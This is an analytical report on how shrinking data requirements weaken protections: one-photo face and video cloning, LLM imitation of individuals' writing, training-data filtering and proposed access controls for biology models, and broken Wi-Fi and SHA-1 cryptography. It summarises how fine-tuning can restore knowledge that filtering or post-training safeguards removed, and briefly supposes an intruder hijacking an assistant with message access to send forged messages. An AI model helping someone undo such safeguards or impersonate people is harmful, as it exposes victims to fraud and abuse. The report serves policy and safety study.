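Microsoft's *VASA-1* needs one photograph and a recording of speech. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained its encoder to separate a picture of a face into appearance, identity, head position and facial movement. They did this by exchanging these parts between video frames and penalising the system when, for example, a change of expression also changed the person's identity. The photograph supplies the appearance and identity, and a second network generates head and facial movements to fit the speech.

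A photograph contains no movement, so this second network had to learn it from other people, using about 500,000 clips of roughly 9,500 of them. When Xu and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the clips, the lips matched the sound equally well, but the head moved less. Their measure of head movement fell from 0.316 to 0.229, compared with 0.405 in real video.

A clone made from one photograph can therefore have realistic teeth and gestures that are not the target's own. A stranger would have no reason to notice, though a close relative might. This mismatch may be the facial equivalent of the "transfer gap" in language models, where only data about the target can remove the remaining error.

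Face swaps need an existing picture or video to put the face in, but text-to-image generators can create the whole scene. *DreamBooth* (2022) showed how to fine-tune one of these generators on 3 to 5 pictures of a subject so that it could place the subject in new scenes. It demonstrated the method on animals and objects, and viewers probably tolerate small errors in a dog more than in a human face.

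*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of downloadable models fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person, found that some of the most popular ones were trained on around 200 pictures, while many were trained on as few as 20. By early 2024, several research groups had published methods that need no fine-tuning and instead pass an identity vector from one photograph to an image generator.

### Stills, talking heads and live calls

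By 2026, commercial video models could generate video with sound from one photograph. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 produces several connected shots within 60 seconds, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that an Alibaba model was only 14 points behind ByteDance's in a public ranking of models that turn an image into video with sound. If those points work like chess ratings, viewers would prefer ByteDance's video to Alibaba's about 52% of the time.

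| Year | System | Source material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Korshunova and colleagues | about 60 photographs | face swap in a still image |
| 2017 | Suwajanakorn and colleagues | 14 hours of video | talking head |
| 2017 | First face-swapping programs | hundreds or thousands of photographs | face swap in video |
| 2018 | *FSNet* | 1 photograph | face swap in a still image |
| 2019 | Zakharov and colleagues | 1 to 32 frames | talking head |
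| 2019 | Siarohin and colleagues | 1 photograph | talking head |
| 2020 | *Iterative Text-based Editing* | 3 minutes of video | talking head |
| 2022 | *DreamBooth* | 3 to 5 photographs | new still images |
| 2024 | Identity-vector methods | 1 photograph | new still images |
| 2024 | Xu and colleagues | 1 photograph | talking head in real time |
| 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 1 photograph | video with sound |

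The numbers in this table go up as well as down because the systems do different things to different standards, so a halving time calculated from the whole table would be meaningless. One photograph was enough to swap a face into a still image in 2018, but putting a person into an entirely new image took several pictures until about 2024. For talking heads, one photograph was enough in 2019, yet a 2020 system still used three minutes of video to get better results. The date a capability arrived also depends on the quality required. Mirsky and Lee (2020) note in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* that some systems could already animate any face in 2017, but only at low resolution or for part of the face.

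Once one photograph was enough, resolution became a more useful measure of progress. The talking heads of Zakharov and colleagues were 224 pixels wide in 2019, VASA-1's were 512 pixels wide in 2024, and Seedance 2.0 produces video about 2,000 pixels wide. Resolution doesn't guarantee realism, and automatic scores for realism can mislead, as they do for voices. VASA-1's lip movements scored higher than those in real video (7.96 against 7.19), even though its overall video quality was clearly worse.

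Replacing a face live in a call is harder than making a recording, because the impostor cannot discard a bad attempt. The software has to run in real time and still work when a hand passes in front of the face. But a call shows a small, compressed picture, which hides some errors.

Speed was the main obstacle for some early systems. Suwajanakorn and colleagues needed 3 minutes on a 24-core processor to produce 66 seconds of video. A 2016 system could already transfer one person's expressions to another's face live, but it first needed a few minutes of video of the target. The 2019 system of Zakharov and colleagues could draw a frame in 13 milliseconds on a newer graphics card, fast enough for a call. *Low Bandwidth Video-Chat Compression using Deep Generative Models* (2020) animated a single reference frame for a legitimate purpose, reducing the data sent in video calls.

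VASA-1 produced 40 frames a second on one desktop graphics card, after an initial delay of 170 milliseconds. It animates a face from speech, so in principle one photograph and a few seconds of a person's voice could be enough to fake both the face and the voice on a call. Microsoft did not release the model, but in August 2024 *Ars Technica* reported on a free program that could put a face from one photograph onto live webcam video. The data needed for live face replacement had therefore fallen to one photograph by then, about five years after the first talking-head videos made from one photograph.

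The best-known fraud of this kind apparently relied on prepared video rather than live replacement. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Police said they believed the fraudsters had downloaded video of the colleagues in advance and added fake voices.

Detection software helps only if it recognises the method an attacker uses. Xu and colleagues trained a detector that distinguished VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. Afchar and colleagues had reported detection rates of 98% and 95% for two earlier forgery methods, but they found that one trained network could not handle both efficiently. A detector's high score on known fakes is therefore weak evidence that it will catch fakes made by a new system.

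### Replacing one kind of material with another

A data barrier can also fall when an attacker replaces scarce material with something easier to find. Video frames can replace photographs, and footage of another person can replace footage of the target's mouth. In February 2026, a photograph also seemed to replace a voice recording.

Pan Tianhong, a popular Chinese video creator, gave ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 a photograph of his face. The model produced video with a voice almost identical to his own, though he had supplied no recording. ByteDance quickly stopped accepting realistic pictures and videos of people as references, TechNode reported. Two of its apps also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar.

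A face gives some clues to a voice, such as the speaker's age and sex, but far too few to reproduce it. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model also recreated Pan's office and showed him from behind, which it could not have worked out from a picture of his face. It had probably learned these details and his voice from his published videos, and used the photograph only to identify him.

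If so, this substitution works only for people already in the pooled data, and the attacker may need no source material beyond a way to identify them. This fits the additive form of Tucker and colleagues' model, in which enough pooled data reduces the requirement to zero. Given a photograph of a private person whose voice it has never learned, the AI model would produce a plausible voice, but not that person's. Public figures are again the most exposed in this respect. Soon after ByteDance released the AI model in China, a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt led six Hollywood studios to demand that the company stop training on copyrighted material.

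Requiring a live recording partly restores the data barrier, because an attacker can more easily find a photograph of the target online than obtain a recording made on request. In September 2025, OpenAI similarly required people to record themselves before its video model Sora 2 could put them into videos. A good enough live clone could defeat such a check, and, as with voices, anyone running a downloaded model can skip it. ByteDance began releasing Seedance 2.0 internationally in March 2026. OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026) noted concerns about unauthorised likenesses but no reported harm at that point.

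Synthetic pictures are a less convincing substitute. People who are not celebrities usually have few pictures available, so *Using GANs to Synthesise Minimum Training Data for Deepfake Generation* (2020) tests whether a small set of generated pictures can replace a large set of real ones. But the model that generated the pictures had learned from many real pictures of the same celebrity. The experiment could therefore show that a small, varied set is enough, but it did not reduce the number of real pictures needed at the start.

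### Who became exposed

In 2018, the easiest targets were actors, pornographic performers and politicians, because they had the most pictures online. In KQED's *Deepfakes*, the journalist Samantha Cole said the process used hundreds of photographs, and users were already discussing whether they could clone the faces of people they knew.

The need for several hundred pictures had already stopped protecting people who shared a lot of their lives online. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a private woman in her 40s whose face appeared in a fake pornographic video. The requester had supplied 491 photographs of her, many from her Facebook account, and volunteers finished the video in two days. Other users of forums for such videos requested fakes of coworkers, classmates and friends.

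When cloning a face took 20 pictures, a much larger group was at risk, including many people with an ordinary social media account. What people post hardly matters once a single picture is sufficient. A staff page, a school photograph or a friend's group picture may be enough, and someone who knows the target can take a photograph themselves.

Sexual images are the best-documented harm. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 2.2% reported being victims of fake sexual images, and 1.8% admitted to behaviour such as making or sharing them. The share of victims could be higher, because some people never learn that such images of them exist.

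South Korean police recorded 156 cases of deepfake sex crime in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024. Most of the suspects in 2024 were teenagers, which suggests that the crime no longer takes much skill or money. It is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from lower data requirements, since the software also became easier to use and victims may have become more willing to go to the police.

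*Deepfakes on Demand* found about 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. An estimated 96% of the models depicted women, and the targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Researchers could count these models because someone had fine-tuned and published a separate file for each person. A system that works from one photograph doesn't need such a file, so similar counts will miss a growing share of the abuse.

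## Imitating a person's writing

To imitate someone's writing, a program has to produce new text that a reader or an authorship test accepts as that person's. Language models write fluently, but in experiments published up to November 2026 they usually could not copy a writer as easily as other models copy a voice from a few seconds of speech or a face from one photograph. Chatbots given a few pages of someone's writing mostly failed established authorship tests. Models fine-tuned on much more of a person's writing did better, and strangers were far easier to convince than friends.

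### A few examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste some of a person's texts into a chatbot and ask for a new one in the same style. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tried this with 400 everyday authors. They gave six models five texts by an author and a summary of another text by the same author, then asked for that text in the author's style. A verification program judged whether the imitation and the real text had the same author. An attribution program picked the five likeliest authors from the 50 to 150 in each collection. For comparison, some models received only the summary. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

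| Type of text | Passed verification, no examples | Passed verification, five examples | Right author in top five, no examples | Right author in top five, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% |

With examples of the author's writing, 96% of the imitated emails passed, but 86% passed even without any. Each imitation had the same content as the real email, and a chatbot's default style is probably close to ordinary office prose. The attribution results show more clearly that the examples helped. Most of the benefit came from the first few, since raising the number from two to ten changed the scores very little.

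In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in another person's style, so that the content could not help the imitation. They used emails from the energy firm Enron, text messages and tweets. Six authorship tests mostly rejected the imitations, though they were least confident about the emails. A one-sentence request worked about as well as an elaborate procedure with several drafts.

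Two of the six tests rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Part of the reason seems to be that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, so its text didn't look like any one person's writing.

Newer models did not do much better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, the model received three reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a review of a different kind of product. A neural network turned the texts into vectors, much as speaker verification does with voices, and an imitation passed if its distance from the examples was below 0.265. On average, real reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart.

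Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, and the other five models passed between 0% and 2.5%. GPT 5.2's imitations were at an average distance of 0.449 from the examples, so they resembled the target's writing less than another customer's reviews did. An earlier study found that ChatGPT also failed to copy the style of product reviews. Stronger models have appeared since January 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

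Gemini succeeded largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its 200 reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the examples, and telling it not to copy only reduced the number to 690. Gupta and Ishihara do not count this as imitating a style. That might not matter to a fraudster, unless the recipient recognised a sentence from an earlier message.

Most people would probably be harder to imitate than these reviewers, because the researchers chose the 100 whose writing varied least, and nearly all the models did better with more consistent writers. Having an unusual style made no clear difference.

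### Fine-tuning on a person's writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of well-known authors with imitations by expert writers. The researchers asked 28 people from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three chatbots the same instructions, including 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. Readers saw an original passage with one human and one AI imitation, and chose the imitation closer to the author's style.

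| Readers | Chose the prompted AI | Chose the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | about 29% | 74% |
| 516 general readers | about 51% | 80% |

The study reports these preferences mainly as odds ratios, which are 0.16 and 1.06 for prompting and 8.16 and 16.65 for fine-tuning. These ratios compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, which in effect squares the preference, so even 16.65 does not mean near-unanimity. Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

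Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, with a range of $25 to $276. At the study's price of $25 per million tokens, that range implies about 0.9 to 11 million tokens of training, counting any repeated passes. Authors with more text in this range were no easier to imitate, so less than an author's complete works might be enough, though the experiment did not test smaller amounts.

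The AI competed with other imitators, so the result does not show that readers would mistake its passages for the author's own. Famous authors are also easier for GPT-4o to imitate than most private people, because the model had probably learned about these authors before fine-tuning.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could imitate private people. The researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight model on the messages of 12 people, using examples that paired a stretch of conversation with the person's real reply. Then 114 participants who knew these people held three-minute chats with either the person or a copy and judged which it was. The copies in this table could also look up summaries of the person's past conversations.

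| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| Best prompted model | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the full set of examples | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

With 500 examples, a small model matched the best prompted model using less than $5 of computing. More examples kept improving the copy, so the amount of source material still matters for writing, whereas voice cloning gains little from recordings beyond two or three minutes. The participants were unusually suspicious, since they rejected the real person 29% of the time.

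### Strangers and friends

How much text an attacker needs depends heavily on who will read the result. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several copies of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the copies' replies alongside the volunteer's own. The strangers, who had read only a basic profile, preferred one copy's replies to the real ones, while the friends ranked the real replies first most often.

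Fine-tuning mainly helped the copies match the volunteer's style in everyday chat. Looking up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences, and the best copies used both methods. Automatic scores improved as the message history grew from one year to about eight, then levelled off. One volunteer is too few to establish a general requirement, but eight years of messages is far more data than a three-second clip.

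Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave an AI copy of the lead author even more material. He supplied 434,085 messages from his conversations, about 39% of which he had written, plus a personality test and a short autobiography. The system used the older Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning and looked up relevant passages before each reply. Twenty of his friends chatted with him and the copy together, without knowing that either was an AI, and had to say which one was him.

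Thirteen friends chose the author and seven chose the copy. Guessing would give ten correct choices on average, so the sample is too small to show whether they could tell the difference. In ten other games, the copy competed with a human friend imitating the author and won seven.

The friends' comments are more useful than the scores. Several noticed that the copy exaggerated the author's habits, using too many emojis and opening with "Yo bruh" three times. It also missed shared memories. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The copy was given the same exchange but did not pick up on the subject. The rules discouraged direct questions about the past, such as what last year's birthday present was, because the answers would have immediately shown which one was the author.

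### What an interview reveals

Opinions are easier to infer than shared memories. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 US adults using a two-hour interview with each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. In the revised version of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes.

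The simulations gave the same answer as the person 69.4% of the time. The participants themselves repeated only 79.5% of their answers two weeks later, so that is a more realistic maximum than 100%. Always choosing the most common answer would already score 59.3%. The interview therefore closed about half the gap between knowing nothing about a person and matching their own consistency.

Most of that gain remained with much less text. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a summary of the facts, which removed the person's way of speaking. The model was therefore relying mainly on what people said about their lives. Even the full interviews did not improve its predictions of how people would behave in economic games with real money.

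An interview that covers family, work and politics contains much more personal information per word than ordinary correspondence, so 1,300 words of someone's emails would usually reveal less. A model can infer a person's likely opinions from what it knows about similar people, but it cannot infer what two colleagues agreed on Tuesday, however much data it has about other people. An attacker has to obtain that information somewhere, so this part of the data barrier will not shrink steadily as models learn from less data.

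### How much a short text reveals

A short text also contains much less information than a short recording. VALL-E represents a three-second clip with 1,800 codes of 10 bits each, or 18,000 bits. In three seconds a person says about eight words, or perhaps 45 characters, which take 360 bits as plain text. Most of the bits in the clip do not identify the speaker, but some carry pitch, accent and tone, which are present almost all the time. Writing habits appear only when there is an occasion for them, so an email without a semicolon reveals little about how its author uses semicolons.

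Authorship tests are more accurate on longer texts. In a benchmark described in the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), the F1 score for authorship verification, which is 1 when a test makes no errors, rose from about 0.78 for 25-word texts to nearly 1 for 900-word texts. In *AuthBench* (2026), the lowest error rate was 10.4% for short documents and 4.8% for the longest.

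Text messages are even harder to attribute. *Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features* (2020) tested a program that had learned from more than 500 messages by each of 20 people. The program identified which of them had written a set of 20 new messages about 88% of the time, but only 41% of the time when given a single message. These experiments tested recognition rather than imitation, but an imitator can't learn a habit that the sample doesn't show.

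The lack of information in short messages also helps the attacker, because the recipient of a two-line forgery has very little to check. An attacker needs a close copy of someone's style for a long exchange, but a much rougher copy is enough for a single request to pay an invoice.

### Impersonation by email

An authorship test can detect patterns that no reader would notice, such as a slightly too varied vocabulary, but it does not check whether an invoice mentioned in the message exists. A colleague might know, but is often busy and has no particular reason to doubt the sender. Gupta and Ishihara point out that deceiving a person may therefore be considerably easier than passing a test.

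In email fraud, the imitation mainly has to fool a colleague. The recipient usually pays or refuses before anyone analyses the style, and authorship tests become useful later, in an investigation or in court. An imitation can fool readers and still fail such a test, as in a murder case that Zeng and Nini describe. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. He fooled some of the recipients without any AI, probably helped by how much he knew about her life, but forensic linguists later showed that he used semicolons in different grammatical positions than she did.

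A convincing email may not need to copy anyone's style closely. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), a study of 9,000 people at a large university found that fraudulent internal emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals. It is less clear how much a close imitation of a particular colleague would add. Testing this on real targets raises ethical problems, so *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate how suspicious such emails seemed.

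The facts in an email are harder to fake than its style, at least for someone outside the organisation. An attacker who breaks into a mailbox gets both, along with years of emails for fine-tuning a model. More software now has access to people's message archives. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. An intruder who took control of an assistant with that access could use the person's past messages to write new ones, then send them from the person's account.

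## Biology models: keeping data out of training

Some developers of biology models deliberately leave hazardous categories of data out of training, so that the model never learns the abilities that depend on them. This creates the kind of data shortage that protected people by accident in the case of voices, faces and writing. In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed also controlling who can obtain such data. Both measures work only while a model cannot acquire the missing ability from other data or from a small amount of the withheld data.

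For biology models, the target is a field of knowledge instead of a person. The source material is data on the hazardous category, and the pooled data is everything else the model learns from, such as the genomes of harmless organisms.

### Why laboratory data are scarce

Biology models have to learn from large collections of measurements because, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out, the rules of biology are mostly unknown. By contrast, programmers can improve a chess program without new data because they know the rules of the game.

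One of these collections, a public archive of genetic sequences, holds more than 50 petabytes. But a sequence alone doesn't reveal everything it does in a living organism. Finding out usually takes experiments, which require laboratories, equipment and trained staff. Researchers also have to describe each experiment in enough detail for others to combine the results. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of the National Academies report, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Part of the problem is organisational. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes American biological data as highly siloed and hard to combine.

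Producing new laboratory data takes money and skill, whereas an attacker can copy a photograph from a website for free. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that data may be one of the best places to apply controls, since computing power and code are already easy to get.

### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is a DNA model developed by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and the chip company NVIDIA. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next nucleotide (one of the four chemical letters of DNA) instead of the next word. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans.

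For safety reasons, the model's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. They then published the model's parameters, code and training data. Leaving data out of training is one of the few safeguards that still applies once anyone can download a model.

The exclusion had the intended effect. Arc Institute's 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports that the model became worse at tasks involving human viruses. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from harmful viruses, the results were "effectively random". The model remained capable in other areas, with over 90% accuracy at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in tests on a gene linked to breast cancer. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar loss in ESM3, a protein model whose developers left out viral proteins. Such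 exclusions also make a model less useful to people who study viruses to prevent disease.

Follow-up work found that further training on a comparatively small amount of new data can restore part of an ability that was removed by excluding data. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also describes this weakness for policymakers.

### Filtering a language model's training text

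O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how well this kind of safeguard lasts in language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full dataset for one model and versions without documents about biology that people could misuse for others. They tested the models on harmless facts that tend to accompany hazardous knowledge, so the study did not measure dangerous abilities directly.

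The filter had up to two stages. A simple search first looked for words from a list of technical terms and passed about 92% of documents. A small classifier could then examine the rest and keep those that were not really about the unwanted subjects. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the 9.36% to 4.96%, which suggests that nearly half of what the word list removed there was harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

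A model could beat chance on the original test without knowing the subject. Each question had four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

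The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after ordinary training. Those added safeguards also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models further on unrelated encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge that is still in the model, whereas filtering leaves much less of it there to recover.

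Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the text the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. The project that produced their test questions and scientific text had spent over $200,000, and that material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data.

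Filtering caused no observed loss of general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on questions from 53 subjects outside biology, on reading comprehension and on common sense. But the filter removed about one document in twelve, so standard tests could miss some losses. All of these models were also weaker than other open-weight models of their size, so the result may not hold for leading models.

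The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, because they lacked certain facts but could still understand text. A second safeguard, added after training, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack in the study. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, but the model might then add little, because a person could use the same tool.

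A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can also be helpful, because a company that runs the model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted library for approved researchers but not for other users.

Filtering seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for changing its behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove.

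### Five levels of control

When one developer leaves data out of a model's training data, other people can still find it online. Developers also have little guidance on what to exclude. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that some developers voluntarily leave out viral data based on their best guess.

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), published in *Science*, Pannu and eleven co-authors ask governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of data on pathogens and leave almost all other data open. More than 100 researchers, including four of the twelve co-authors, had endorsed an earlier, more general statement against harmful uses of AI in biology, which also called for controls on data access. Axios mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the framework in *Science*.

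*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by some of the same researchers, sets out five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). These are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
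| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity, security keys and hidden marks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure system |
| BDL-4 | How viruses with pandemic potential could become worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance, and the strictest monitoring |

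The secure system at the two highest levels is a trusted research environment, which health researchers already use for patient records. Researchers send their programs to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside too, since its parameters could reveal much of what it had learned.

The rules would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif argues in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, that trying to withdraw published data would probably be futile and could harm public health work. Most of the data that future biology models will need does not exist yet, so controls on new data could still matter a lot.

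An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review their decision by a fixed deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the scheme could also make it safer to publish models, because the data needed to undo a filter would be harder to get.

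### Costs to research and problems of enforcement

The National Academies doubt that anyone can identify the risky data in advance. It is hard to tell which training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Developers therefore can't remove just the records behind a harmful prediction and keep those behind a related useful one, such as predicting whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. They would have to exclude large amounts of data, which the National Academies consider impractical and more likely to hinder research.

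The data levels avoid part of this drawback, because approved researchers could still use the restricted data. But approval can be slow. US government committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. The proposal includes deadlines and a right of appeal because of these problems.

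Delays in data access would matter most at the start of an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, but someone would first have to decide that it is serious. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Vaccine developers were using early research data before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions while the scale of the threat was still unclear. An automatic exception for newly discovered diseases would be faster, but would release data when scientists knew least about the danger.

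Enforcement is difficult because data cross borders easily. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme will last only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Some of the technology is also unfinished; for example, hidden marks that could trace a leaked file do not reliably survive editing. Trusted research environments would need enough computing power to train large AI models, which is expensive, and existing ones are unproven for training on that scale.

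### Whether better models make withheld data more important

The data levels are based on the assumption that a model learns an ability mainly from data closely related to that ability. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that experimental results matter most, because living things are too complex for a model to work out a virus's effects from its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict certain traits from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from a few types of data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) likewise warns that large collections of data from unregulated organisms may contribute to advanced abilities.

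Better models could make each withheld record matter more or less, depending on how they improve. The made-up curve from the discussion of voice recordings, f(d) = d/(d + 10), can illustrate both cases if d is the number of units of withheld data an attacker has obtained.

| Type of improvement | Performance with no withheld data | Gain from the first unit | Gain from the eleventh unit |
|---|---|---|---|
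| None | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Each unit becomes worth ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Other data replace 18 units | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Because of the access effect, a small leak does much more damage if models learn more from each record. Withholding data then becomes more valuable, but also harder to do well enough. If general models can replace the withheld data with other data, each record matters less, and the restrictions burden researchers while protecting very little.

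Evo 2 is evidence that excluded data is not easily replaced, at least for models of its generation. Training on trillions of nucleotides from other organisms did not make up for the missing viral data. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, however, ordinary text replaced a great deal of Python code, perhaps because text and code have more in common than viruses and other organisms do. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. *Build biological data access controls*, published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, says that nobody is doing the work needed to confirm that controls would cause a meaningful delay.

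The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* will not remain a reliable margin either. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size, and Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models gain more from pretraining. If a later model needed a tenth as much text to learn the same material, that text would probably cost less to assemble.

The proposed Pathogen Data Board would base its rules partly on how much data a project collects, so those rules would protect less as models learn more from less data. Suppose the board exempted projects with fewer than 10,000 records from controls. If models later learned as much from 1,000 records, the board would have to lower the limit to 1,000 to keep the same protection, and it could not recall the smaller datasets already published. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to revisit its rules regularly, but it may not know when a limit has become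 too high. As Pannu told Axios, "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends".

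## Wi-Fi encryption and SHA-1: how two broken algorithms were retired

Cryptographers have retired many algorithms whose protection was weakening, and they usually publish how much data or computing each new attack needs. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, had a data barrier, since an attacker could recover a network's key only after capturing enough of its traffic. SHA-1, an algorithm used in digital signatures, relied instead on the amount of computing needed to break it. Both stayed in use for years after researchers showed how to break them. SHA-1 is the more useful case for forecasting, because it had official end dates and a published forecast of attack costs that can be compared with what happened.

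### WEP and the packets an attacker needed

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) encrypted each packet, a small unit of network traffic, with a secret key. *Breaking 104 Bit WEP in less than 60 seconds* (Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin, 2007) quotes the 1999 Wi-Fi standard, under which WEP was meant only to stop "casual eavesdropping". The standard specified 40-bit keys because US export rules restricted stronger cryptography at the time. An attacker with fairly modest computers could try every 40-bit key, so some manufacturers offered 104-bit keys, of which there are 2^64 times as many.

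The longer keys did little to stop an attack that Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published in 2001. They showed that some packets leak a little information about the key, and that the work of recovering it grows only in proportion to its length. A 104-bit key was therefore less than three times as hard to recover as a 40-bit one. The attacker mainly needed source material, in this case packets from the target's network.

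Early versions of the attack needed roughly 4 to 6 million packets. A network sends new packets for as long as people use it, so an attacker with an ordinary laptop could recover a key in one or two hours. The data requirement delayed attackers but excluded almost none of them. By contrast, an attacker who needs more than the ten seconds of speech someone has online can't count on getting it by waiting.

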